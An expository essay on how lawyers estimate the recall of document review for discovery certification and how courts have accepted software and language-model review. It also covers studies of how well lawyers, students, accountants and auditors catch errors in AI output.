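Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 26(g) requires a lawyer to sign every discovery response. According to the court in *Taylor v. Trigeno*, the lawyer who signs certifies, to the best of their "knowledge, information, and belief formed after a reasonable inquiry", that the response complies with the rules, has no improper purpose and is reasonable in the circumstances. Under *Rule 26. Duty to Disclose; General Provisions Governing Discovery*, a court must impose a sanction if a certification breaks the rule without substantial justification.

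The rule also contains the words "complete and correct", and lawyers disagree about what they cover. McConnell (2019) objects to opponents who demand a certificate that discovery is complete, and quotes the rule as applying those words to disclosures, which a party must make without waiting for a request. But EDRM's *Fed.R.Civ.P. 26(g) Was Violated by Permitting Client Searches With Minimal Oversight* describes a court that also applied them to discovery responses, and found a violation because the lawyers had let their clients run the searches with little supervision.

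On either reading, the lawyer vouches for what a reasonable inquiry found. A lawyer can therefore sign honestly while knowing that the search missed some documents, though it is hard to know how many.

### Lawyers who thought they had found 75%

Blair and Maron (1985), in *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System*, showed how badly lawyers can misjudge the share of relevant documents a search has found. They studied a database of just under 40,000 documents, about 350,000 pages, assembled for the defence of a large corporate lawsuit. The two main defence lawyers wrote 51 requests for information, and two paralegals turned them into keyword searches. The lawyers read the results and asked for more searching as often as they liked. Each search ended only when a lawyer stated in writing that it was satisfactory, meaning the lawyer believed it had found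 more than 75% of the relevant documents, the minimum the lawyers had decided they needed to defend the case.

Blair and Maron then measured 40 of the searches. Precision averaged 79%, but recall averaged 20%. To estimate what the searches had missed, they took random samples from parts of the database likely to contain relevant documents. The lawyers graded these samples without knowing that the documents came from outside their own search results. The estimate left out relevant documents elsewhere in the database, so the true recall was probably lower.

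The searches failed because people describe the same thing in different words. For one request, about an accident, employees who might have been to blame wrote about an "unfortunate situation" or a "difficulty". The minutes of one meeting opened with the remark that everyone knew why they were there. For another request, the paralegals used three key terms, and the researchers later found 26 more that led to relevant documents.

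The lawyers made this mistake even though they knew the case. About four in five of the documents they received were relevant, so the results looked good, and they did not see the documents the searches had not retrieved. When the lawyers ran five of the searches themselves, their average recall was 15.2%, against 10.7% for the paralegals, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Blair and Maron's 20% recall figure comes from one lawsuit and a 1980s keyword system, so it can't be used to estimate how much a modern search finds. The reason the lawyers were overconfident still applies. Anyone who reads the results can judge their precision, but estimating recall requires reading some of the documents the search rejected. Blair and Maron's check took six months and cost almost half a million dollars, which few parties to a lawsuit would pay.

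### A senior lawyer as the answer key

Measuring recall also requires someone to decide which documents are relevant. TREC, a series of public tests of search systems, ran a Legal Track on document review from 2006 to 2011. In the track's first year, the organisers gave a second assessor 25 documents that the first had judged relevant and 25 that the first had judged irrelevant for each request. The two assessors agreed about 76% of the time, according to OrcaTec (2009).

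*Overview of the TREC 2009 Legal Track* (Hedin, Tomlinson and colleagues, 2009) describes a test built around an invented securities fraud complaint and seven document requests. Eleven teams searched 569,034 emails from Enron, the failed energy company. Each request had a Topic Authority, a lawyer who played the senior attorney responsible for certifying the response to the court. Teams could normally question that lawyer for up to ten hours. Other reviewers then graded samples of the emails, and teams could appeal any grade to the Topic Authority, whose decision was final.

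The appeals showed that the first grades were unreliable. Every team that appealed won at least 70% of its appeals, and on one request the University of Waterloo won 462 out of 473. The organisers discarded one reviewer's batch of 501 documents, perhaps because that person had graded them against all seven requests instead of one. On another request the teams made so few appeals that Hedin and colleagues regard the final scores as unreliable.

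A single Topic Authority gives everyone the same standard of relevance, but that standard is the responding side's. The Topic Authority considered legal strategy and tactics as well as subject matter, and the lawyer who made the request might have set a different standard.

The results also varied greatly between requests. A team from the law firm Cleary Gottlieb and its partner Backstop found an estimated 77% of the emails about football and gambling on it, but only 20% of those about a type of commodity deal. A lawyer could not have used either figure to certify a response in a new case. Courts have instead looked to samples from the case itself, the kind of local evidence Reynolds calls replacement.

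### Checking a search of one million documents

Suppose a company searches one million documents. The search returns 100,000, and the company's lawyers read them all and find that 80,000 are relevant, so precision is 80%. A lawyer then reads a random sample of 2,400 of the 900,000 documents left behind and finds 24 relevant ones. The share of relevant documents among the discards is called elusion:

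Elusion = 24 ÷ 2,400 = 1%

Documents missed ≈ 1% × 900,000 = 9,000

Recall ≈ 80,000 ÷ (80,000 + 9,000) ≈ 90%

A different random sample would have given a slightly different answer. The 95% margin of error for elusion is:

1.96 × √(0.01 × 0.99 ÷ 2,400) ≈ 0.4 percentage points

Elusion is therefore probably between 0.6% and 1.4%, so the search missed about 5,400 to 12,600 documents, and recall is about 86% to 94%.

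Lawyers often choose a sample of about 2,400 because it gives a margin of at most two percentage points, whatever share of the documents is relevant. That margin applies to that share, not to recall. If the search had found only 8,000 relevant documents, the same 24 relevant documents in the sample would give an estimated recall of 47%, with a range from about 39% to 60%. Tradennick and Pickens (2018) likewise warn that proving sufficient recall is especially difficult when relevant documents are rare.

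The calculation also assumes that the lawyer reads the sample correctly. If the lawyer wrongly marked 1% of the irrelevant documents as relevant, the count would double to 48 and estimated recall would fall to 82%. The margin of error does not cover such mistakes. Hedin and colleagues give the same caveat about their intervals, which were already wide. Waterloo's recall on the commodity deals, for instance, was 78%, with an interval from 48% to 100%.

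Even a perfectly graded sample leaves open whether the search missed a decisive document. If the 900,000 discards include a single email in which a manager admits that the company knew of a defect, the sample has about a 1 in 375 chance of containing it. Recall also counts all relevant documents equally, so missing that email lowers it by the same amount as missing a lunch invitation that mentions the product.

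The sample also does not test whether the lawyers defined relevance correctly. If they think the request covers only the accident, they will reject emails about earlier warnings in both the main review and the sample. Estimated recall stays at 90% even if the search missed every one of those emails.

Finally, recall does not measure whether the company withheld privileged documents. A letter from the company's lawyer about the accident counts towards recall because it is relevant, even though the company has to keep it out of the documents it hands over. Accidentally sending it to the opponent would leave recall unchanged.

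### How courts came to accept software

In *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe*, Peck (2012) wrote what appears to be the first court opinion to approve technology-assisted review, in which software learns from lawyers' decisions how to identify relevant documents. Five women had sued an advertising group and its public relations subsidiary, MSL, for sex discrimination, and MSL had about three million emails to search. Both sides accepted the software in principle but disagreed about how to use it.

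Senior lawyers were to label a random sample of 2,399 emails, along with others found by keyword, and the software would score the rest from 0 to 100. The lawyers would then correct it over seven rounds of at least 500 documents each. Finally, they would check another random sample of 2,399 discarded documents for important ones. MSL agreed to show the plaintiffs every non-privileged document from these steps, including the irrelevant ones.

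MSL also wanted to stop after reviewing the 40,000 highest-scoring documents, at an estimated cost of $200,000. Peck refused to fix a cutoff before anyone knew what it would leave out. He had written earlier that he cared less about the science inside the software than about whether it found relevant documents with high recall and precision. He did not approve a particular product or the use of such software in every case. He also said the plaintiffs were wrong to rely on the "complete and correct" clause.

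Three years later, in Rio Tinto v. Vale, Peck again wrote for the same court, saying it was "now black letter law" that courts would permit such software (quoted in Paul Hastings' *When the AI Is the Reviewer*). In Hyles v. City of New York (2016), he treated the choice of method as the responding party's, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Federal magistrate judge treats LinkedIn's Relativity aiR workflow as TAR* (2026).

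Some courts then addressed how lawyers should check the result. The order in *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litig* (Gilbert, 2018) sets out the most detailed procedure. Maura Grossman, the special master who signed it, had been one of the Topic Authorities in 2009. After the review, a lawyer who knows the case reads 3,000 documents: 500 marked relevant in the review, 500 marked irrelevant by a person and 2,000 excluded by the software. The lawyer does not know which group a document came from, so cannot repeat the earlier decision by default. A review done entirely by people has to pass a similar test.

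The order describes a recall of 70% to 80% as consistent with an adequate review, but recall alone does not decide whether a review is adequate. The opponent receives the relevant documents that the review missed, apart from privileged ones, and the two sides discuss whether these add anything new. A review with 85% recall could fail if the missed documents were important, and one with 65% could pass if the missed documents were near-copies of what the opponent already had. This partly addresses the problem of missing decisive documents, but only for those in the sample.

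In Tremblay v. OpenAI (2024), the parties disagreed about whether to measure recall or elusion. According to the law firm Sidley, the court ordered each side to disclose its method of checking and its end-to-end recall, the share of the collection's responsive documents that its whole process found.

### Language models make the final decision

In Schulte v. LinkedIn (2026), a federal court in California let LinkedIn use a language model to decide which of 204,444 documents were responsive. It is the first federal decision to accept such a use, according to Peck (2026), a former judge, in *Court greenlights generative AI for document review*. Six months earlier, in January 2026, practitioners writing in LegalTech News' *Guardrails Before Greenlights* (2026) doubted that language models would substantially replace ordinary relevance review that year.

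LinkedIn's tool, Relativity aiR, works from lawyers' plain-language descriptions of what they are looking for, rather than learning from labelled examples. It gives a recommendation for each document, with reasons and citations to the text, and people check samples from each category. ComplexDiscovery points out that software has been excluding documents nobody read since the workflows approved in Da Silva Moore. In traditional reviews, though, lawyers usually read the documents the software selected before handing them over. ComplexDiscovery argues that when nobody reads most of the documents for relevance, the reasonable inquiry under Rule 26(g) consists largely of designing the prompts, taking samples and keeping records of the checks.

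The plaintiffs objected that LinkedIn had used 25 search strings to shrink the collection before applying the model, and they asked for elusion estimates and error rates. They did not challenge the use of the model itself. The court rejected both the objection and the request. It found that the plaintiffs had not shown the strings to be deficient, and that running the tool on all the files of 19 employees, several terabytes of data, would be disproportionate. It also held that the parties' agreed protocol required LinkedIn to disclose only that it was using such a tool. To get error rates, the plaintiffs would first have to identify a specific gap in the documents they received.

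A week later, the same court approved a very different agreement in James v. Cerebras Systems. According to eDiscovery Today's *Comprehensive ESI Protocol Includes Hyperlinked Files, Generative AI and More* (2026), the parties agreed to disclose the model, every prompt and any earlier filtering, and to report changes to a prompt within three business days. They also agreed to check a random sample of the documents the model excluded, and they expected elusion of no more than 3%. Under a separate provision, a party does not lose privilege by handing over a privileged document. Minerva26's *You Can't Compel What You Didn't Negotiate* (2026) advises parties that want such information to negotiate for it before the review starts.

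A British tribunal was more cautious in Gormsen v. Meta (December 2025), where it neither required nor prohibited AI-assisted review. According to ComplexDiscovery, the tribunal said the technology was neither experimental nor generally inappropriate when used to supplement human review under rigorous checks. It also questioned whether language models could handle such a complex case.

### Why a court can rely on the number

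At its best, the procedure gives a recall estimate more support than a benchmark score has. The sample comes from the documents in dispute, so nobody has to assume that a tool that worked on Enron's emails will work on LinkedIn's. The responding party discloses its method, so the other side can ask about a strange prompt or a department whose documents are missing. The other side also has a strong reason to look for faults, while a benchmark's readers may have no such reason. A named lawyer signs the response and risks a sanction if the inquiry behind it was not reasonable.

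The opponent's position has varied most between cases:

| Case | What the other side could see |
|---|---|
| Da Silva Moore (2012) | Every non-privileged document used to train or check the software, including irrelevant ones |
| Broiler Chicken (2018) | The recall estimate, the decisions on all 3,000 sampled documents and copies of the relevant ones missed |
| Tremblay (2024) | The search terms, the method of checking and end-to-end recall |
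| Schulte (2026) | The search strings, the name of the tool and an outline of the checks, but no error rates |
| Cerebras (2026) | The prompts, the earlier filtering and the results of the sample check |

Schulte therefore provides weaker support for the numbers than the other cases. LinkedIn's lawyers still have to sign, but only LinkedIn has the data to calculate elusion. The plaintiffs can look for gaps, for example by checking whether an email thread breaks off or a senior manager's messages are missing.

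### How a party could game the check

Critics object that the party being checked controls much of the check. It usually chooses the software, applies the filters and decides what counts as relevant. This control creates opportunities for abuse, but does not show how often parties abuse it.

Removing relevant documents before measuring recall makes it look higher than it is. If keywords had already eliminated half of the company's relevant documents in the million-document example, the sample would still give a recall of 90%, but the company would have found 45% of all its relevant documents. In the 2009 TREC test, one team searched the whole collection for emails about financial forecasts and found an estimated 17.5% of them. When it first narrowed the collection to selected employees, it found 2.9%. The Broiler Chicken order explicitly assumes that the collection is adequate before sampling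 begins, and leaves the parties to negotiate the search terms and which employees to include.

A party can also prefer whichever measure makes it look better. A 3% limit on elusion is easy to meet when few documents are relevant. In four of the seven TREC requests, less than 1% of the emails were relevant, so software that rejected every email would have met the limit. An opponent would notice receiving nothing, but might not notice if a search found only a third of the relevant documents. In the million-document example, elusion of 3% would mean 27,000 missed documents and a recall of 75%. This is a good reason to insist on recall as well, as the Tremblay order does.

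The lawyer's definition of relevance is harder to check. If the lawyer reading the sample marks only 12 of the 24 relevant documents as relevant, estimated recall rises from 90% to 95%. Under the Broiler Chicken order, the opponent learns that the lawyer marked the other 12 irrelevant but does not receive copies, so it has little basis for objecting. The plaintiffs in Da Silva Moore would have seen those 12. Peck had insisted that they also see the irrelevant training documents, so that they could object if MSL was training the software to reject relevant ones.

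Companies resist such openness because it means giving an opponent documents it had no right to request. A court can limit the intrusion by letting the opponent audit a sample. In the Uber passenger litigation (2025), the court let Uber review samples of the plaintiffs' social media activity, see which items the plaintiffs' lawyers had marked responsive and dispute those decisions, according to JD Supra's *2026 eDiscovery Guidance from 2025 Cases*.

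Sampling could also test the filters applied before the software. LinkedIn could have had lawyers read 2,400 random documents that its search strings had excluded, without running the model on several terabytes of files. At MSL's 2012 estimate of $5 a document, the reading would have cost $12,000, plus the cost of preparing the files for sampling.

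## Trials and field records of professionals checking AI output

A lawyer can estimate how many relevant documents review software missed by sampling the ones it rejected. When a language model drafts a memo, the usual safeguard is a person who checks the draft before anyone relies on it. Reynolds's equation for defects after review depends on how well that person checks, but benchmark scores do not measure this. Researchers have partly measured it, mostly with law students rather than practising lawyers or auditors.

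### Errors that survive a quick check

Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested three legal research products: Lexis+ AI from LexisNexis, and Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI from Thomson Reuters. Each product searches a legal database and passes the texts it finds to a language model, which writes the answer. The researchers preregistered their 202 questions, filing them before the test so that they could not choose questions after seeing which ones made the tools fail. Eighty were general research questions, 70 depended on a jurisdiction or date, 22 contained a false premise and 30 asked for simple facts about cases.

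The team graded whether each answer was correct and, if so, whether its sources supported it. An answer counts as a hallucination if it contains a false statement or cites a source that does not support its claim. For example, "The Constitution protects same-sex marriage" is true, but an answer that cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning, as support for it counts as a hallucination. A correct answer with no citation counts as incomplete.

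| Tool | Accurate answers | Hallucinations | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | About 17% | 219 words |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 19% | About 17% | 175 words |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | About 42% | About 33% | 350 words |

A fourth person graded a sample of 48 answers without seeing the original grades and agreed with them on 85.4% of the answers. Westlaw's longer answers probably explain part of its higher error rate, because they contain more statements that can be wrong. If every word were equally likely to contain an error, Lexis+ AI's error rate would rise from 17% to about 26% if its answers were as long as Westlaw's, which would close roughly half of the gap.

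In one answer, Lexis+ AI linked to a real decision that no court had overturned, but relied on that decision's description of *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court had overruled. A lawyer who checked only that the linked case existed and was still in force would have missed the error. Magesh and colleagues consider such errors potentially more dangerous than invented cases, because finding them requires reading the source and knowing its history.

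The queries date from March to May 2024, so the rates are too old to describe what the two companies sell now. Later tests of other products still find faults. In one, reported in *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026), experienced defenders at a public defender's office put 100 queries to NotebookLM, a Google tool that answers from documents the user supplies, and 66% of the answers had problems. These included incomplete answers and missed legal nuances as well as invented material, so the figure does not mean that hallucination has become more common.

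A reviewer could also use a second model to check the citations. *When Citations Mislead?* (Demir and Canbaz, 2026) tested seven models on 3,396 short claims about decisions by New York's highest court, giving them the full text of the decisions. The decisions supported a quarter of the claims, contradicted half and did not address the rest. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, was right 97% of the time and accepted 3.5% of the unsupported claims. If a firm's memos contained 1,000 such claims, 50 of them unsupported, the model would accept about two of the unsupported ones at that rate.

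The weakest model accepted 49% of the claims that the decisions did not address, so the choice of checker matters a great deal. Some labels also apply a stricter standard than a lawyer would. One claim said an appeal concerned "leaving the scene of a personal injury accident", while the decision cited only the section of the statute that makes this a crime. Demir and Canbaz count accepting the claim as an error because those words are not in the decision. A checker of this kind also cannot identify a controlling case that the memo left out.

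### Law students with and without AI

*Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024) reports the first randomized trial of AI help with legal analysis. GPT-4 made law students much faster but improved their work only slightly and inconsistently. Newer tools did better in *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026), which compared o1-preview, an early OpenAI model that reasons before it answers, with Vincent AI, a product that searches legal sources. According to Law Quadrangle (2025), the University of Michigan law school's magazine, 127 students each completed two tasks with each tool and two with neither. The tasks included drafting a contract and writing to a client.

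Vincent AI and o1-preview both improved the quality of the work and raised productivity on five of the six tasks, with statistically significant gains of 50% to 130%. AI World's *Legal AI past the productivity question* (2026) reports that the finished work contained about as many hallucinations with Vincent AI as without AI, but that o1-preview introduced new ones. The students could have corrected those errors before handing in their work, but missed them. The count covers only the finished work, so it doesn't show how many other hallucinations the students caught.

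The form of AI help also matters. In *Building a Better Lawyer*, Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues gave 206 law students legal complaints with AI-generated summaries or highlighting. Highlighting cut the time by 30% with no measured loss of quality, while summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality. Readers have to check a summary against the complaint, which uses up the time it was supposed to save, whereas highlighting keeps the original words in front of them.

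Minnesota Law's *Research Insights* describes a trial by four of the school's professors, with about 100 students, on whether AI weakens students' own reasoning. The students first combined five sources into a statement of an unfamiliar legal rule, and the group using Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro produced work 50% to 70% better than the group without AI. Both groups then applied the rule to a client's problem without AI, and the group that had used AI earlier did better again. The professors had predicted that early use would harm understanding, according to Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?*, whose author commented on a draft of the study.

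Finally, all the students had 20 minutes to revise their memos with Gemini. Weaker memos often improved, but some of the stronger ones got worse. Part of this pattern could appear without any AI, because a memo that gets an unusually high grade will tend to get a lower one when someone grades it again. No group revised without Gemini, so the trial can't show how much of the change Gemini caused. A firm that uses AI to polish good drafts at the last minute should still compare the versions before sending one out.

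### Debt cases in Los Angeles

The most detailed evidence on review comes from default judgments, which courts can grant when a defendant does not respond. Only 6% of defendants respond in debt collection cases at the Superior Court of Los Angeles County, so court staff must find defects in the claims themselves. They have about four minutes per case to check more than a dozen requirements. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment. They found that 4% had defects that should have prevented judgment, 10% had inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount, and 32% needed amendment before judgment.

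The researchers worked with the court's judges and attorneys to build an assistant based on GPT-4.1. For each requirement, it searches the case file, extracts quotations and confirms that they appear in the original. It then recommends "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied", with links to the pages. The researchers chose this order because earlier studies found that models make fewer unsupported claims when they select the evidence before writing the answer.

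In the trial, 66 law students received 80 minutes of training and reviewed 12 cases each, with up to ten minutes per case. The comparison covers 204 case reviews with the assistant and 204 without it. Students with the assistant were 25.9% faster on the average requirement, and their accuracy was 5.3 percentage points higher.

| Requirement | Students alone | Assistant alone | Students with assistant |
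|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment date and time limit | 78% | 87% | 88% |
| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 94% | 95% |
| Debtor's address | 85% | 89% | 92% |
| Record of who has owned the debt | 88% | 92% | 93% |
| Proof that the debtor agreed to the debt | 95% | 96% | 98% |
| Sworn declaration | 97% | 98% | 99% |
| Amount requested matches the complaint | 90% | 93% | 91% |
| Simple average | 88.4% | 92.7% | 93.7% |

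The accuracy figure also counts the many requirements that had no defect. The published recall rates imply that students working alone caught about 67 of the 89 defects and students with the assistant caught about 75, so about 14 were missed even with AI help. Both groups missed half of the six defects in the record of who had owned the debt, a kind of defect that should prevent a judgment. Students with the assistant sometimes accepted a wrong recommendation on a point that students working alone got right, but they caught most of the assistant's mistakes.

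Other law students produced the answer key by labelling each case three times and taking the majority view, so it probably contains some errors. The study website also marked any requirement left unfinished after ten minutes as satisfied, which may have hurt the slower, unaided group's results. Court attorneys know the task much better than the students did but have less than half the time, and the trial doesn't show what net effect those two differences would have. Few of these studies include practising lawyers. One, cited by Worledge and colleagues, found large time savings for four software-licensing lawyers but did not measure the change in accuracy.

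### Accountants who accept and auditors who resist

Choi and Xie (2025), in *Human + AI in Accounting*, surveyed 277 accountants and analysed records from 79 small and medium-sized firms that use AI accounting software. Murray (2025), in *AI Is Reshaping Accounting Jobs by Doing the “Boring” Stuff*, reports that accountants who used AI finished monthly statements 7.5 days sooner and spent 8.5% less time on routine processing. Their records were also 12% more detailed, for example dividing a payroll total into bonuses and benefits.

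More detailed accounts are easier to check but not necessarily correct. The firms chose whether to adopt AI, so better-run firms may have adopted it sooner. The survey has a similar weakness, because nine of the accountants worked for a partner firm and nearly all the others used its software, as the blog post *Some good news for human accountants in the face of generative AI* (2025) points out.

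The software reports a confidence level for each output. Senior accountants tended to step in when confidence was low, while junior staff were more likely to accept the output anyway. These warnings are therefore less useful when junior staff do the checking, and firms often give routine checking to their most junior people.

Experienced auditors can trust AI-based advice too little. The University of Illinois business school (Gies Business, 2026) describes two experiments on whether auditors accept advice that specialists produce with AI. In the first, some auditors wrote about their strongest professional skills and others about their weakest. They then worked through an audit case in which some of the information was labelled as relying more heavily on AI. In an article for the Illinois CPA Society (2026), the researchers conclude that experienced auditors who lack the digital skills their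 firms now want react defensively to such advice. This can do as much damage as accepting a false assurance if it leads them to reject a correct warning, such as one about an invented customer.

These experiments measure willingness to use advice. They do not test whether auditors detect a wrong figure in an AI-prepared workpaper, and research on that question is at an early stage. In *How Does Generative AI Automation Affect Auditors' Motivation and Judgment Quality?*, Holmstrom and Peters propose to test whether automating one audit task makes auditors less motivated and worsens their judgement on the next.

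### Why reviewers miss errors

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount evidence against it. Its strength seems to vary with the task, the interface and whether people have to account for their decisions, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

*Bias in the Loop* (2025) gave 2,784 crowdworkers a task close to an auditor's checking, in which they compared carbon emission figures with tables from company reports. The researchers told participants that an AI had extracted the figures, but had prepared them by hand to control the errors. Four of the seven figures that counted towards the results were wrong. Participants judged 66% to 68% of these seven figures correctly, while rejecting every figure would have scored 57%.

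People with a favourable view of AI missed more errors. When participants had to supply the right number for each figure they rejected, they rejected fewer figures, so they missed more errors but raised fewer false alarms. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no meaningful difference. It also did not matter whether the first three figures were all right or all wrong, which suggests that early errors do not make people check more carefully later. Lawyers and auditors have more training and more to lose than crowdworkers, so the percentages do not apply to them. But correcting errors also takes extra work in professional offices, where an associate who rejects a citation has to find another.

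An experiment in software development shows that AI help can make inspection worse. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Requirements Engineering*, Broccia, Arora and colleagues (2026) had 34 students look for faults such as ambiguous wording and contradictory numbers in the specifications of two video games. Each student worked once with ChatGPT and once without. They detected faults less accurately with ChatGPT and saved no significant time, and those who used ChatGPT first learned less from the first session. The Los Angeles assistant may have helped because it asked fixed questions and showed the evidence for each answer, but the two studies also differ in many other ways.

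Professionals do not always rely too heavily on AI. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, found that tools for assessing defendants' risk have had at most a very modest effect on decisions. It found no evidence that judges use them as a shortcut, and cites a study in which the tools' influence declined over time. Encountering AI errors may also make people more careful. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) reports a survey of 380 Indian law students in which those who had come across invented citations said they checked more often, though nobody observed them checking.

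### Errors that reached courts and clients

Court records include examples of lawyers failing to check AI output properly, in one case even after a specific warning. In 2025, two firms, Ellis George and K&L Gates, filed a brief with several invented citations. The special master, a lawyer the court had appointed to handle the dispute, questioned two of them. The firms then filed a "corrected" version that still contained at least six other AI-generated errors, according to eDiscovery Today's *Automation Bias* (2025). They had to pay $31,100 towards the other side's legal fees and tell their client what had happened.

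Opposing lawyers also miss such errors. In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), a California appeal court fined a lawyer $10,000 for a brief in which 21 of 23 case quotations were invented. It refused to award the other side its fees, partly because that side had not alerted the court to the fabrications. In *Al-Haroun v. Qatar National Bank* (2025), an English solicitor relied on his client's research, and 18 of the 45 authorities cited did not exist. Solicitors Journal's *Inside the growing judgement gap* counts 64 British cases of confirmed or suspected hallucination in court filings.

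Consultants have had similar failures. In October 2025, Deloitte's Australian firm agreed to refund part of its fee for a government report after an academic noticed invented references. The report also contained a made-up quotation from a court judgment. It was consultancy work, not an audit, but it had passed internal review at one of the world's largest accounting firms.

These records include only failures that somebody detected, so they can't be used to calculate an error rate. They are also likely to overrepresent invented cases, because anyone can show that a case does not exist by searching for it, while a real case that does not support the argument may pass as ordinary weak advocacy. Successful reviews are missing too, because a firm that catches an error before filing leaves no public record of it.

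Surveys suggest that many organisations do little checking of AI output. About 72% of accounting professionals in a study for the Scottish accountants' institute feared that generative AI would make mistakes, according to Scottish Financial Review's *Gen AI will make mistakes, say 72% of accountants* (2026). Yet only 27% of respondents whose organisations use generative AI told McKinsey that employees review all of its content before use, according to Accounting Today's *Errors in Deloitte report underscore need for care with AI*. In another survey, reported in Accounting Today's *84% of execs trust AI is accurate*, 26% said that AI errors had reached a board or an outside audience. This is the share of respondents who remember at least one such error, not the share of documents that contained errors.

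### Who has to answer for the work

The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024) applies existing ethics rules to generative AI. Lawyers must understand a tool's limits well enough to use it competently, and they remain responsible for the work. How much they must check depends on the tool and the task. For example, a lawyer who uses AI to summarise a large set of contracts may not have to read them all if the lawyer has already checked the tool's summaries of a smaller set against the contracts and found the summaries accurate. This check resembles the sampling that supports a certification under Rule 26(g).

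Courts are stricter about citations. The *Noland* court held that the lawyer responsible for a filing must have personally read and verified every authority it cites, wherever the citation came from. In *Al-Haroun*, an English court called on the leaders of law firms and barristers' chambers to take practical measures to ensure compliance, because guidance alone had not been enough.

Audit regulators likewise leave responsibility with the auditor, and the IAASB's guides on technology leave the existing requirements in place. In June 2025, Britain's Financial Reporting Council published guidance on documenting the use of AI in audits, together with a review of how the six largest firms approve automated tools. The review found that the firms did not formally monitor how those tools affected audit quality. A firm may therefore know how many of its teams use a tool without knowing whether those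 teams detect more misstatements with it.

#### Where the EU draws the line

The EU's AI Act regulates systems according to their intended use. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including helping a court research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a case. The list does not cover a law firm's own research tools or the audit of company accounts, so professional rules remain the main constraint on most of this work.

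Under Article 6(3), even a system on the list escapes the high-risk rules if it poses no significant risk of harm, including by not materially influencing the outcome of decisions. It must also do at least one of the following:

- perform a narrow procedural task;
- improve the result of work that a person has already completed;
- detect patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing a person's assessment unless someone properly reviews it;
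- prepare material for an assessment.

A system that profiles people can never use this exemption. The Act's introductory text gives sorting incoming documents into categories as an example of a narrow task, and indexing and searching files as examples of preparatory ones. Many ranking and labelling tools would seem to qualify, but this depends more on a label's effect than on its form. A court that sorts papers into "complaint" and "invoice" is organising its files. The Los Angeles assistant's label "Not Satisfied" is a recommendation on a legal requirement, so a European court could hardly call it preparatory. A version that only highlighted passages would be harder to classify, because a busy judge might read only those passages.

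Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can understand the output, override it and stop the system. The people overseeing the system must also be able to remain aware of the danger of "automatically relying or over-relying" on its output, a phrase from Article 14(4) that *Why Avoid Generative Legal AI Systems?* (2026) quotes but attributes to 14(3). This awareness may do little to prevent over-reliance when a reviewer has only four minutes per case.

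The original text of the Act applied these requirements from August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them for the uses in Annex III until December 2, 2027 at the latest. Whether a court's supplier must comply today therefore depends on the amending law as well as the 2024 text.

### When review adds little or does harm

Critics of mandatory review can point to much of the same evidence. The Los Angeles court rejected none of 92 randomly sampled requests for default judgment on the requirements that Worledge and colleagues audited, although six had defects that should have prevented judgment. In the trial, the assistant alone did better than the unaided students on all seven requirements. Adding a student raised average accuracy by only one point, a gain that was not statistically significant, and lowered accuracy on one requirement.

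In a Stanford study, AI answers to 40 contract-law questions won 75% of nearly 3,000 blind comparisons with answers by 16 law professors, according to Leodex's *Stanford Study*. Evaluators flagged 3.5% of the AI answers as potentially harmful, compared with 12.1% of the professors'. People can favor longer answers, as lawyers did when comparing memos in *JudgmentBench*, but length less obviously explains the difference in flagged answers.

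Whether review improves accuracy depends on two rates. Let *a* be the system's accuracy, *c* the share of its errors that reviewers correct, and *o* the share of its correct answers that reviewers wrongly change. Then:

Change in accuracy = (1 − a) × c − a × o

The assistant's average accuracy was 92.7%. If the students corrected half of its errors, that alone would have added about 3.7 points. The actual gain was one point, so they would also have changed about 3% of its correct answers to wrong ones. If reviewers behaved the same way with a system that was right 99% of the time, they would add 0.5 points by correcting errors and lose about 3 by introducing new ones, so accuracy would fall to about 96.5%.

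This calculation treats all errors as equal, but they rarely are. A company whose sound debt claim is wrongly rejected usually has to file more paperwork, while a person may lose part of their wages if a bad claim is wrongly accepted. Review can therefore be worthwhile even if it lowers overall accuracy, as long as it prevents wrongful acceptances. Reviewers may also defer more to the system or pay less attention when errors are rare.

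To find out whether professional checking helps with a given task, a court or firm would need to compare the system alone, the reviewer alone and the two together on the same cases. Independent experts should prepare the reference answers without seeing the system's output. The reviewers should be the people who will do the job, with their normal workload, and the test should last for weeks so that their attention has time to fade. The organisers should count corrected errors and newly introduced ones separately, by type and severity, and include omissions, such as a controlling case missing from the draft.

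Such a test takes more reviewing when the system makes few errors. To estimate the share of errors that reviewers catch to within ten percentage points, the test needs about 100 errors. If the system is wrong 1% of the time, reviewers would have to read about 10,000 outputs to encounter that many. The organisers could plant errors instead, but reviewers who encounter one on every tenth page may become more alert than in ordinary work. A sensible compromise is to plant a few realistic errors among normal cases and collect the results over several months.

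If the system alone does better, the organisation could have people check only a random sample of outputs and those where an error would do the most harm. Opinion 512 already allows something similar for contract summaries, but under *Noland* a lawyer must still read every case cited in a court filing, even if the citation tool has been right 99.9% of the time.
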